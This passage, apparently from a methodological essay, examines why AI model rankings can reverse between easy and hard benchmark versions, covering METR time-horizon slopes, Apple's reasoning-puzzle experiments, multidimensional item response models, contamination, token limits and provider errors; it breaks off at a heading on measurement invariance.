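A tie near the ceiling may hide a real difference in ability. The models with abilities of 3 and 4 will sometimes get the same score on 100 easy items, and a harder test would then separate them. Going from a tie to a clear lead isn't a reversal, and the harder test gives the better estimate of which model is more able.

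Near the ceiling, a small lead may also be due to chance. On MATH-500, OpenAI's o3 scored 99.2% and xAI's Grok 4 scored 99.0%, a difference of one problem. If Grok 4 scored higher than o3 on a harder test, that would not establish a reversal, because a one-problem lead doesn't establish that o3 is better on MATH-500. Small leads are similarly uncertain on benchmarks of safe behaviour where nearly every model scores close to 100%.

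But a high score on easy items can include errors that a ceiling can't explain. Suppose model G passes 50% of items of difficulty 5, which implies an ability of 5. It should then pass 99.3% of items of difficulty 0 and fail only three or four out of 500. If it fails 50, its score of 90% is still high, but the ceiling can't have caused the extra failures, because a ceiling only makes differences in ability harder to see. A second model with an ability of 3 would pass 95.3% of the easy items and 11.9% of the hard ones. The reversal would be real, with the second model leading G by more than three standard errors on the easy items and trailing it by 38 points on the hard ones.

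Such failures may still come from wrong answer keys, time limits or answers in the wrong format, and an analyst should rule these out first. Running the test again shows whether the model fails the same items each time. Meng and colleagues had ten attempts per problem for most of the older models on LiveCodeBench. On easy and medium problems, the results of repeated attempts correlated at 0.76, where 1 would mean a model always passed or always failed a given problem. Most failures on these problems were therefore repeatable, and averaging over more runs would not have removed them.

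## Models whose success falls at different rates

Two AI models can truly change order on one kind of task if one model's success rate falls faster than the other's as tasks get harder. Standard item response models rule this out because they describe each AI model with one number, its ability. METR's statistical model of AI agents on software tasks gives each AI model two numbers, so it can represent a reversal.

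### METR's time-horizon model

METR's tasks take people anywhere from a second to about 30 hours. In a March 2026 note on its methods, METR gives the probability that an AI model passes a task with human completion time t as

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here h is the 50% horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced as the time humans need for tasks that the AI model completes with 50% probability. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. The slope β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of t lowers the log-odds of success by β ln 2, or about 0.69β.

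A success rate of 80% means odds of 4, so the 80% horizon is the value of t at which β(ln h − ln t) = ln 4. Solving for t gives

h₈₀ = h(1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon, h₈₀, is a quarter of the 50% horizon, h, when the slope is 1, and a sixteenth when the slope is 0.5. The two horizons also determine the slope, which is ln 4/ln(h/h₈₀).

The curves of models A and B cross at the task length where their logits are equal:

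β_A(ln h_A − ln t) = β_B(ln h_B − ln t)

ln t = (β_A ln h_A − β_B ln h_B)/(β_A − β_B)

If the slopes are equal, the ranking doesn't reverse at any task length. The formula then reduces to a Rasch model with ability β ln h and difficulty β ln t, and the AI model with the longer 50% horizon also has the longer horizon at every other success rate.

Any difference in slope makes the curves cross somewhere. Suppose one model has a 50% horizon of 5 hours and a slope of 0.6, and another has a horizon of 5 minutes and a slope of 0.7. Their curves cross at about a ten-billionth of a minute, and no task is that short. A fitted crossing is evidence of a reversal only if it lies well inside the range of task lengths that the models attempted.

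### Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR published an example of this reversal in late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer 50% time horizon than OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but a shorter 80% time horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min) | 27 min | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min (1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min) | 32 min (9 to 80 min) | 0.85 |

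With these slopes, the curves cross at about 46 minutes, where each model passes about 74% of tasks.

| Human time | Claude Opus 4.5, predicted | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% | 95% |
| 15 minutes | 85% | 88% |
| 46 minutes | 74% | 74% |
| 2 hours | 63% | 56% |
| 4 hours | 53% | 42% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 28% |

The success rates of Codex-Max and Opus 4.5 cross at a task length of 46 minutes. Codex-Max leads by at most 4 points on shorter tasks, while Opus 4.5 leads by 14 points on 8-hour tasks.

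The overlap between the confidence intervals doesn't by itself refute the reversal. According to METR's report on Codex-Max, errors in different models' horizons are highly correlated, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which all the models share. But a reversal requires both leads to be real, and the lead at 80% is only 32 minutes to 27. If Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is as uncertain as Codex-Max's, the correlation between the two errors would have to exceed 0.98 for that lead to pass the significance test for reversals.

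In January 2026 METR enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose to 5 h 20 min, with an interval of 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min. METR did not re-estimate Codex-Max in that comparison, so we can't tell from it whether the reversal holds on the larger test.

In March METR corrected its fitting procedure, which had mistakenly penalised steep slopes. The penalty had flattened every model's curve, generally lowering 80% horizons and raising the 50% horizons of strong models. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The late-2025 figures predate the correction, so both slopes in the table are probably too low.

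### Earlier and newer models

The two rankings had already disagreed in mid-2025. When GPT-5 came out, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compared the model's horizons with the previous records. xAI's Grok 4 held the 50% record at 1 h 50 min, ahead of o3's 1 h 32 min, but o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the 80% record at 20 min. Those figures imply a slope of about 0.91 for o3 and less than 0.81 for Grok 4. GPT-5 beat all three models on both measures.

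Claude Opus 4.6 has a slope similar to its predecessor's. METR's March note gives it a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and other figures in the note imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which gives a slope of 0.59. The late-2025 horizons of OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to Codex-Max imply slopes between about 0.73 and 0.95, with no clear trend.

It is harder to tell whether the pattern continues in the newest models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives no 80% horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on the 228 tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the model capabilities that matter for AI research and development are getting harder to measure.

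### Failures on easy tasks

The best argument that models' success rates really fall at different speeds as tasks get harder is that some capable models fail easy tasks more often than their success on hard ones would suggest. For a long time, errors in answer keys made this difficult to check.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, addressed this by cleaning parts of 15 older benchmarks. They inspected every question that at least one of several leading models got wrong, corrected errors in the answer key, and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions. They call the results platinum benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible. Faulty questions had caused 77% of the models' errors on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, and 48% on GSM8K, which contains longer school problems.

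Some of the genuine errors that remained followed a pattern. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first one more than 85% of the time. A model with this pattern will keep making the mistake even if it does well on harder questions.

The error counts include a possible reversal between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version) and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the five easier mathematics benchmarks, which have 968 questions in total, Sonnet made 4 errors and Flash made 13. On 268 high-school mathematics questions, Sonnet made 21 and Flash made 6. These differences have z values of about 2.2 and 3.0, which would be significant for a pair chosen in advance. But 24 models form 276 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction for that many raises the threshold to about 3.6. The high-school questions also cover topics that the easier ones don't, so Flash may have made fewer errors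 on them because it was better at those topics.

Most of the results don't show a reversal. Vendrow and colleagues found that models considered more capable tended to make fewer errors on the easy questions. GPT-4o, for example, made fewer than GPT-4o mini.

Those models are now old, but failures on easy tasks have not disappeared. Opus 4.6 failed some of METR's tasks that take people less than 15 minutes, and agents struggled with many of the shortest desktop tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. Nguyen and Fithian also found that failures tend to repeat. A model in METR's data usually attempts each task several times, and in 83% of cases all the attempts had the same result. If attempts were independent, METR's fitted curves with a common slope would predict about 60%. So a model's failures on short tasks are mostly repeated failures on particular tasks rather than occasional failures across all of them.

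A repeated failure can still come from a broken task. METR reviewed Codex-Max's failed attempts and found seven problematic tasks, some ambiguous and others dependent on tools that the agent didn't have. Excluding them raised Codex-Max's 50% horizon from 2 h 42 min to 3 h 28 min. GPT-5's horizon also rose by 28%, so these tasks had lowered both estimates without favouring either model.

### How a few short tasks flatten a curve

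METR's fitting method is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. It chooses the h and β that maximize the likelihood of the observed results. Each failure lowers the log-likelihood by −ln(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of success. That is 0.7 when p is 50% and 6.9 when p is 99.9%. Unexpected failures on short tasks therefore produce a shallower curve, which predicts more failures on those tasks. It also predicts more success on very long tasks, where there are few results to contradict it.

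METR tested the size of this effect by replacing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Opus 4.6 was the only model METR tried whose 50% horizon dropped much, probably because it was closest to the upper end of the task range.

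In January 2026 METR warned that its 20%, 50% and 80% horizons are not fully independent, because a curve with two parameters can't fit high and low success rates separately. An AI model that gets better at tasks near its 20% horizon can therefore get a lower 80% horizon. Opus 4.5 did well on long tasks, which may partly explain why its 80% horizon came out below Codex-Max's, even if Opus was no weaker on short tasks.

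In 2025 there were also few mid-length tasks, with only 14 that took people between 1 and 4 hours, as shash42 points out in *How to game the METR plot* (2025). By one reader's count, Opus 4.5 passed about a quarter of the tasks between 2 and 4 hours, most of which involved cybersecurity, but about half of those between 4 and 16 hours. A curve that can only fall as tasks get longer has to flatten to fit results like these. Its shallow slope would then partly reflect which subjects the tasks of each length happened to cover.

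A handful of tasks can matter even more at the long end. Leaving out the 34 tasks with public solutions or instructions cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the drop came from five research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised them.

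### The case for a common slope

One direct test of separate slopes is how well they predict new results. METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each AI model's curve to its results on the other families, and predicted the model's success on the missing one. Of the methods METR tried, a logistic curve with one slope for all AI models had the smallest errors on both measures of accuracy.

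Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 12 measures of prediction error, and the common slope beat separate slopes on 11. They also fit models with a common slope in which difficulty can rise unevenly with human time, and these did better still. In one of them, each AI model's single ability number, after rescaling, reproduced METR's published 50% horizons for the leading models almost exactly (R² = 0.996). Separate slopes are therefore hardly needed to produce the 50% ranking.

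The slopes could still differ, because a common slope predicts better whenever the true differences between slopes are smaller than the typical error in estimating them, and with about 80 task families that error is large. METR also has stronger evidence that the slopes are similar. It tried pulling each model's slope towards the average by varying amounts, and predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger. If the slopes differed enough to matter, an intermediate pull should have worked best. But the comparison averages over all the AI models, so it could hide one or two with unusual slopes.

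METR's figures imply a common slope of about 0.84, close to Codex-Max's 0.85. Using it lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 8 h 20 min and raises its 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to 96. Applying a common slope to Opus 4.5 and Codex-Max would remove the reversal, because curves with the same slope can't cross. Opus 4.5 would probably lead at both success rates, since even a proportional drop as large as Opus 4.6's would leave its 50% horizon at about 3 h 20 min.

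Shallow slopes are also suspect because errors in the human times make success appear to fall more slowly with task length. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4. Some tasks labeled 8 hours really take 3, so a model that passes them seems to succeed on longer tasks than it does. Others labeled 15 minutes really take an hour, so failures on them look like failures on easy work.

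To estimate the effect, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to no noise. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 36% to 7 h 38 min, and its 80% horizon rose by 9% to 76 minutes. Its implied slope rose from 0.59 to about 0.77, most of the way to the common value. METR considers this adjustment very uncertain and can't rule out any reduction in the 50% horizon from zero to 60%. It also found little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so noise in the task lengths could have flattened Opus 4.5's curve more than that of Codex-Max, which came out slightly earlier.

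In a later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A uniform increase would leave every ranking unchanged, but an increase of 47% for one model and 28% for another would change their ratio by 15%. That is close to the 19% by which Codex-Max's 80% horizon exceeded Opus 4.5's.

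### A separate rate of careless failures

An AI model with a steep slope can still fail easy tasks if its success rate has a limit below 100%. One alternative METR tried multiplies the logistic curve by 0.995, so that a model fails at least 1 task in 200 however short the tasks are. METR used the same limit for all models, but the limit could differ between them, which would produce reversals even if their slopes were the same.

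Suppose that models J and K both have a slope of 0.84. J's curve has a maximum of 99%, and its logistic part falls to one half at 160 minutes. K's curve has a maximum of 90%, and its logistic part falls to one half at 400 minutes. J then passes 94% of 5-minute tasks and K passes 88%, but on 4-hour tasks J passes 41% and K passes 55%. K is better at long tasks but fails one task in ten for reasons unrelated to length.

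The evidence for a common slope doesn't rule out this kind of reversal, which fits repeated failures on a few simple tasks better than a shallow slope does. Establishing such a reversal would take many short tasks with carefully checked answers, because the two models differ by only a few failures. The platinum benchmarks provide such questions for older models, but METR designed its tasks mainly to measure how long a task an agent can manage.

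There is much stronger evidence that models fail some easy tasks than that the success curves of Opus 4.5 and Codex-Max cross at 46 minutes. The crossing depends on a five-minute difference between two uncertain 80% horizons and on the slope of a curve, which a few tasks can change.

### Reliable completion and occasional success

The 80% ranking is more relevant to someone who will use an agent's work without checking it, but many users need a success rate far above 80%. The fitted curves imply 99% horizons of about 7 seconds for Opus 4.5 and 45 seconds for Codex-Max. Codex-Max's horizon is therefore more than six times as long at 99%, compared with 1.2 times at 80%, and the gap at 99% comes almost entirely from the disputed slopes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and the results would be highly sensitive to broken tasks.

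The 50% ranking suits work in which a failure does little harm and a success is easy to recognise, such as a search for a faster program. Lower success rates may matter more for such work, but Opus 4.5's curve implies a 20% horizon of about 52 hours, far longer than METR's longest task. METR also uses horizons to judge risk, and success on long tasks matters there too.

Retrying helps less than a 50% success rate suggests. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts could therefore raise its success rate from about half to about two thirds, whereas four independent attempts with a 50% chance each would succeed at least once 94% of the time. To go beyond two thirds, GPT-5 would have to solve tasks that it had failed every time.

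For a known mix of tasks, the expected number of successes is more useful than either horizon. Suppose a company has a mix of 15-minute and 4-hour tasks, and that METR's late-2025 curves are right. Codex-Max leads by 3.5 points on the short tasks and trails by 11 on the long ones, so it completes more tasks only if at least 76% of them are short. If failures on long tasks do more harm, the required share is higher.

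A company that needs the same task done every day should try that task several times with each model. Repeated attempts so often have the same result that even a few runs may be more informative than an average over other tasks of the same length.

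## Harder versions that test a different skill

Two AI models can also swap ranks because the harder version of a test requires an ability the easier version hardly uses. ARC-AGI-3, for example, replaced grid puzzles with games whose rules the player has to discover. Statistical models can represent such a change by giving each AI model more than one ability score.

### Models with two abilities

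Suppose that success depends on arithmetic and planning. In the usual multidimensional item response model, the logit of success is

a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d

where θ₁ and θ₂ are an AI model's abilities in arithmetic and planning, a₁ and a₂ are the weights of those abilities for the item, and d is the item's threshold. Raising the threshold makes the item harder for every AI model.

Suppose model A has an ability of 2 in arithmetic and 0 in planning, and model B has 0.5 in arithmetic and 1 in planning. An easy item that needs only arithmetic has a weight of 1 on arithmetic, 0 on planning, and a threshold of 0. A's logit is 2 and B's is 0.5, so A has an 88% chance of success and B has 62%. A hard item has a weight of 0.5 on arithmetic, 1 on planning, and a threshold of 2. A's logit is 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 and B's is 0.25 + 1 − 2 = −0.75, so B now leads with a 32% chance to A's 27%.

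A's lead in logits on any item is 1.5a₁ − a₂, where a₁ is the item's weight on arithmetic and a₂ is its weight on planning. The threshold cancels out, so raising it can't change which one leads. B leads only if planning has more than 1.5 times the weight of arithmetic. Adding two more kinds of item separates the threshold's effect from that of the weights.

| Item | Weights | Threshold | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
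| Easy, arithmetic only | 1, 0 | 0 | 88% | 62% |
| Hard, arithmetic only | 1, 0 | 2 | 50% | 18% |
| Easy, mostly planning | 0.5, 1 | 0 | 73% | 78% |
| Hard, mostly planning | 0.5, 1 | 2 | 27% | 32% |

An evaluator who suspects that the hard version tests a different skill can check by writing easy items that need that skill and hard items that don't. If B leads on the planning items at both levels, the need for planning explains the reversal better than a difference in how fast success rates fall with difficulty. Confirming leads as small as B's would take well over 1,000 unpaired items of each kind.

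In this model, good planning can make up for weak arithmetic, which is unrealistic if a single mistake of either kind ruins the answer. Another type of model multiplies the chances of getting each part right. With thresholds of 0 for both parts, A would pass 44% of such items (0.88 × 0.50) and B about 46% (0.62 × 0.73), so B would still lead.

### Apple's puzzle experiments

The best-known experiment on how rankings change with difficulty comes from Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) compared reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of steps before answering, with standard models, which answer more directly. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "extended thinking" mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with the standard model DeepSeek-V3. Each pair shares an underlying model, so the comparison largely isolates the effect of the reasoning.

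The models solved four puzzles whose size the researchers could vary.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | Rises roughly in line with n |
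| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks from two stacks into one stack in a given order | Rises roughly in line with n |

Each model had 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move meant failure.

Shojaee and colleagues report that the standard models matched or beat the reasoning models on small puzzles and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles. Both scored zero on large ones, although the reasoning models' scores fell to zero at somewhat larger sizes.

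Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning suggests why extra thinking could hurt on small puzzles. The model often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones, which researchers call overthinking. On medium puzzles, it usually tried wrong solutions first and reached the right one late.

The standard models' lead on small puzzles is the less well-supported half of this reversal. Shojaee and colleagues write in their abstract that these models outperform the reasoning models, but in their results section they call them only "comparable to, or even better than" the reasoning models. They report the scores of each pair only in charts. With 25 attempts each, a model that solves a puzzle every time is significantly ahead at that size only if the other fails at least five times. The number of attempts also seems to have varied, since 25 attempts can't produce the 18.2% reported for DeepSeek-R1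 with eight disks. Shojaee and colleagues also dropped answers that didn't follow the requested format, which could have affected the two models in a pair differently.

One comparison gives both models the same total number of tokens and counts a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeds. A standard model's answers are shorter, so it gets more attempts and could lead on small puzzles even if each attempt were no more accurate.

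The reversal can also happen when both versions test the same ability. Suppose a standard model gets each move right 99% of the time and a reasoning model 99.9% of the time, but the reasoning model also ruins 10% of its answers by overthinking, whatever the size of the puzzle. With three disks, which take 7 moves, the standard model solves 93% of puzzles and the reasoning model 89%. With seven disks, which take 127 moves, the standard model solves 28% and the reasoning model 79%. A fixed rate of careless failures on software tasks works the same way.

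Larger puzzles seem to have tested a different skill. The reasoning models failed at about the same sizes even when they were given the solution algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, so their difficulty on large puzzles seems to have been in carrying out a long procedure rather than discovering it. *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* quotes a related objection from Sean Goedecke, who argues that the puzzles require following an algorithm more than mathematical reasoning, and that Tower of Hanoi results with eight and ten disks aren't comparable.

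### Replies to the puzzle experiments

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), attributes the failures on large puzzles to the design of the test. At about 10 tokens per move, the 64,000-token limit leaves room for the full list of moves with 12 disks. Most models failed before 9 disks, so the limit can't explain their failures. Lawsen argues instead that the models stopped early to keep their answers short, and cites an output posted on Twitter in which a model writes that it will stop to keep its answer from getting too long.

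One such output is weak evidence of how models typically fail. Shojaee and colleagues reply that in the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, the first wrong move usually came at around move 40. If a model cuts its answer short, moves should be missing at the end, not wrong near the beginning. They have nevertheless removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the current version of their paper.

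Lawsen also changed the answer format, asking four models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" but gives no figures and acknowledges that there were too few trials for firm statistics. A model can write the program from memory, since the puzzle is a standard programming exercise, but to list all 32,767 moves it must keep track of the disks throughout. The new format therefore tests a different skill, and success with it doesn't show that the models could have carried out the moves.

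River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, yet the original study counted every attempt at these puzzles as a failure. The study's current version leaves them out, which removes an error from the results for large puzzles. But the models had mostly begun to fail at three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 moves.

Lawsen's last objection is that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. In Tower of Hanoi a simple rule gives each next move, while Blocks World offers many possible moves at every step. The results of Shojaee and colleagues support this, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking solved almost every five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but failed the 11-move River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they compare sizes only within one puzzle. They also asked for the shortest solution in Blocks World, although their simulator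 accepted any valid one. This could have hurt reasoning models even on small puzzles, if they spent their effort looking for a shorter solution.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested some of these explanations in a later replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten attempts at each setting. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, so long answers can't have been the whole problem. Having two copies of the model work together made the results worse, with trouble starting at four disks.

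On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the same model reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. Larger puzzles were therefore not always harder. The replication did not include a standard model, so it can't confirm or refute the reversal between small and medium puzzles.

Most of the replies concern large puzzles, which both kinds of model failed. The reversal occurs on smaller puzzles, which are solvable and have short answers, so most of the criticism does not apply to it. It remains uncertain mainly because the standard models' lead on these puzzles is slight and poorly documented.

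Reasoning models can also score lower than standard ones when the content of the test changes. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares models from the same series on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. The reasoning models have a clear advantage on ToMBench, but the standard models score higher on ToMATO in every pairing. This reversal supports a difference in skills rather than an effect of difficulty, because the two tests aren't easy and hard versions of one task.

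### Difficulty without size

A puzzle can become harder without becoming bigger. For *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) created 15 types of puzzle in English and Korean, with 7,500 items in all. They adjusted the program that generates each type until Gemini 3 Flash solved about 75% of the easy items, 50% of the medium ones and 25% of the hard ones. The changes needed to reach these rates varied widely between puzzle types.

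| Puzzle | Change from easy to hard | Size | Gemini 3 Flash, easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding who is guilty from a list of conditions | 9 suspects become 14 | Grows | 79% to 17% |
| Sudoku | 41 given numbers become 33 | Same | 81% to 23% |
| Working out dates | Share of items using a traditional 60-day cycle rises from 34% to 91% | Same | 77% to 19% |
| Decoding an English cipher | One layer of encryption becomes two, and 20–24 letters become 6–10 | Shrinks | 75% to 23% |
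| Naming a relative in Korean | 15 irrelevant remarks become 112, and chains of 4–5 relations become 2–3 | Shrinks | 77% to 31% |

In 7 of the 15 types, the most obvious measure of size doesn't grow from easy to hard. The hard version of the suspect puzzle adds more of the same work, while most hard date items need a calculation that many of the easy ones don't. A reversal on the date items would therefore be a natural result of differences in skill.

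On the kinship puzzle, Gemini 3.1 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 80% to 59% on the easy items but trails it by 59% to 77% on the hard ones. Both models ran at medium reasoning effort with the same output limit. With 100 items per level, the leads have z values of about 3.3 and 2.8, and both would be significant if this pair had been chosen in advance. A Bonferroni correction for the 75 comparisons among the three leading models on all 25 language-specific tasks raises the threshold to about 3.2, and only the lead on the easy items exceeds it.

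A plausible explanation for the reversal is that the easy and hard items test different skills. The easy kinship items require following longer chains of relations, while the hard ones require ignoring irrelevant conversation and telling apart similar Korean terms for close relatives. But the difficulty labels may have favoured Opus, because Choi and colleagues set them with another Gemini model, whose weaknesses Gemini 3.1 may share. The labels are also wrong for Opus, which does better on the hard items than on the easy ones.

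NOLLI's ciphers show that changing the skill tested can reverse a ranking even when difficulty is similar. In the Korean cipher, a model must split syllables into letters, change the letters and reassemble the syllables. Choi and colleagues calibrated the two languages separately, and Gemini 3 Flash passes 51% of the English items and 55% of the Korean ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scores 55.7% in English, against 27.7% for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, but only 0.7% in Korean, against Qwen's 5.7%. With 300 items per language, both differences remain statistically significant after correcting for comparisons between all 66 pairs of the 12 models that scored above 3% overall.

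Choi and colleagues then used a simpler Korean task to look for the step that caused the difficulty. The 12 models averaged 97.9% when they only had to shift letters that were already separate. The average fell to 26.7% when they also had to split the syllables first, and to 28.2% when they instead had to reassemble the syllables afterwards. Breaking a task into steps like this gives direct evidence of which skill it tests, which total scores can't give.

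### How much room a high correlation leaves

Many rankings can reverse even when the abilities tested are closely related. In their audit of MMLU, Paquin and Jain fitted a statistical model with one ability for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and another for all other subjects. Across 1,000 open language models, the two abilities had a correlation of 0.965 after allowing for noise in the scores. The two-ability model predicted unseen answers better than a one-ability model did, and the data made a correlation above 0.99 very unlikely.

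If ability in STEM and ability in other subjects are jointly normal with correlation ρ, a share arccos(ρ)/π of all pairs of models rank in opposite orders on the two. At ρ = 0.965, that is 8.4% of pairs. The share is much higher among models that are close together. The table shows the chance that the model behind in other subjects is truly ahead in STEM, with leads measured in standard deviations of ability.

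| Lead in other subjects | Chance that the order reverses in STEM |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.5% |

The correlation is also high partly because the 1,000 models differ so much, from 3.2 million parameters to over 180 billion. Suppose the ability common to all subjects varied only a third as much, as it might among models a buyer would seriously compare, while the differences between subjects stayed the same. The correlation would be about 0.75, and 23% of pairs would reverse.

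These reversals are between subjects, so they would appear between the easy and hard versions of a test only if the hard version had a larger share of STEM questions or relied more on the skills those questions require.

A top 50 chosen by total score misses about 22% of the best STEM models, but this is weaker evidence for separate abilities. The STEM part has only 3,153 questions, and a top 50 chosen this way would miss 14.4% of the best models on a random set of that size. On random groups of whole subjects, it would miss 22.4%, about the same as on STEM. Removing duplicate models raises the STEM figure to 28.8%. Paquin and Jain therefore treat the 22% as a drawback of relying on the total score, not as separate proof of two abilities.

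They also tested whether stronger models lose more accuracy as STEM questions require longer reasoning. A simple analysis suggested that they do, with a correlation of −0.77 between ability and the change in accuracy. But simulated data without any such effect produced an even stronger correlation, −0.90, because guessing keeps weak models' scores from falling far. After allowing for guessing, they found a real effect, but one far too small to reverse rankings on its own. Each standard deviation of reasoning depth narrows the gap between two models one unit of ability apart by 0.086 logits, so for a question with a discrimination of 1, their order would reverse only at a depth nearly 12 standard deviations above average.

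A second dimension in the data may also reflect a preference for certain answers, which can be extreme. On one BIG-Bench Hard task, Luo and colleagues found that the model BgGPT got all 122 questions with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong. Another model, Hebrew-Gemma, did exactly the opposite. Using the same mix of correct answers in the easy and hard versions keeps such preferences from reversing a ranking.

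### Causes outside the items

Two models can also swap places because of how developers trained them or how evaluators ran the test. For example, one model may have seen the older version in training. Suppose model A would get 80% of the easy items right without having seen them, and model B 85%. If A has memorised the answers to 40% of the items and B has memorised none, A scores 40% + 0.6 × 80% = 88% and leads. On a new, harder version A falls behind B, and the reversal looks like a weakness on hard problems.

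Shojaee and colleagues found a possible case in mathematics. With equal token budgets, reasoning and standard models did about equally well on MATH-500, but the reasoning models did better on the 2024 AIME contest and led by even more on the 2025 one. The gap may have grown because the newer problems need more reasoning, or because the models had seen the older problems in training. People scored higher on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one, while the models scored lower, which could support the second explanation. This evidence is weak, since the contestants changed from year to year.

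A tester can check for memorisation by writing new items as difficult as the old easy ones and seeing whether model A keeps its lead. A puzzle generator makes this fairly easy. When Choi and colleagues generated new items for eight of NOLLI's tasks, Gemini 3 Flash's scores stayed within the intended range in 20 of 24 cases and missed it by at most 7 points in the others. So a difference of a few points between old and new items is not evidence of memorisation, especially if both models' scores move together.

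A limit on output tokens can also reverse a ranking, because harder items usually require more tokens and some models write more than others. In a newsletter post, Epoch AI notes that gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA Diamond, yet some companies that host the model set lower limits. NOLLI's limit was 32,768 tokens, so it could have contributed to the model's poor result on the Korean cipher. Across 11 models, 361 of the 3,300 answers on that task were blank. An evaluator can check for this effect by counting unfinished answers at each difficulty level and running both models again with a higher limit, since a change in their order would show that the reversal depends on the limit.

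The software that gives an agent's model its tools and instructions can affect scores more than the difference between two models does. On SWE-bench Verified, changing this software moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, according to Epoch AI. If an evaluator used one program for the easy version and another for the hard one, either model could gain an advantage on only one version, which could reverse the ranking. Running both models on both versions with the same program removes this problem. Repeating the comparison with a second program shows whether the reversal depends on the choice of program.

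Errors by the company hosting a model can lower its score without showing up on a leaderboard. Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, keeping everything else the same, and found that every model's score varied by provider. Some providers refused requests because of traffic limits, while others returned empty or cut-off answers. The reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss-120b didn't reach Amazon Bedrock through the service that relayed requests to it, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

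Such errors were more common for newer models, whose providers hadn't yet fixed early bugs. A model tested on the hard version soon after its release and on the easy version months later could therefore seem weak on hard items. The remedy is to rerun both versions at the same time, through the developer's own service and at least one other provider, and to repeat requests that failed for technical reasons before scoring.

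## Testing whether items work the same way for all models

Two models of equal ability can swap ranks between the easy and hard versions of a test if some easy items favour one model and some hard items favour the other. The third premise of the no-reversal argument rules this out by assuming that each item has the same curve for all AI models. Psychologists have long tested that premise for people, for example by checking whether an exam question is harder for women than for equally able men. Researchers now apply the same methods to groups of AI models, such as those from one developer or one period.

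### Levels of measurement invariance

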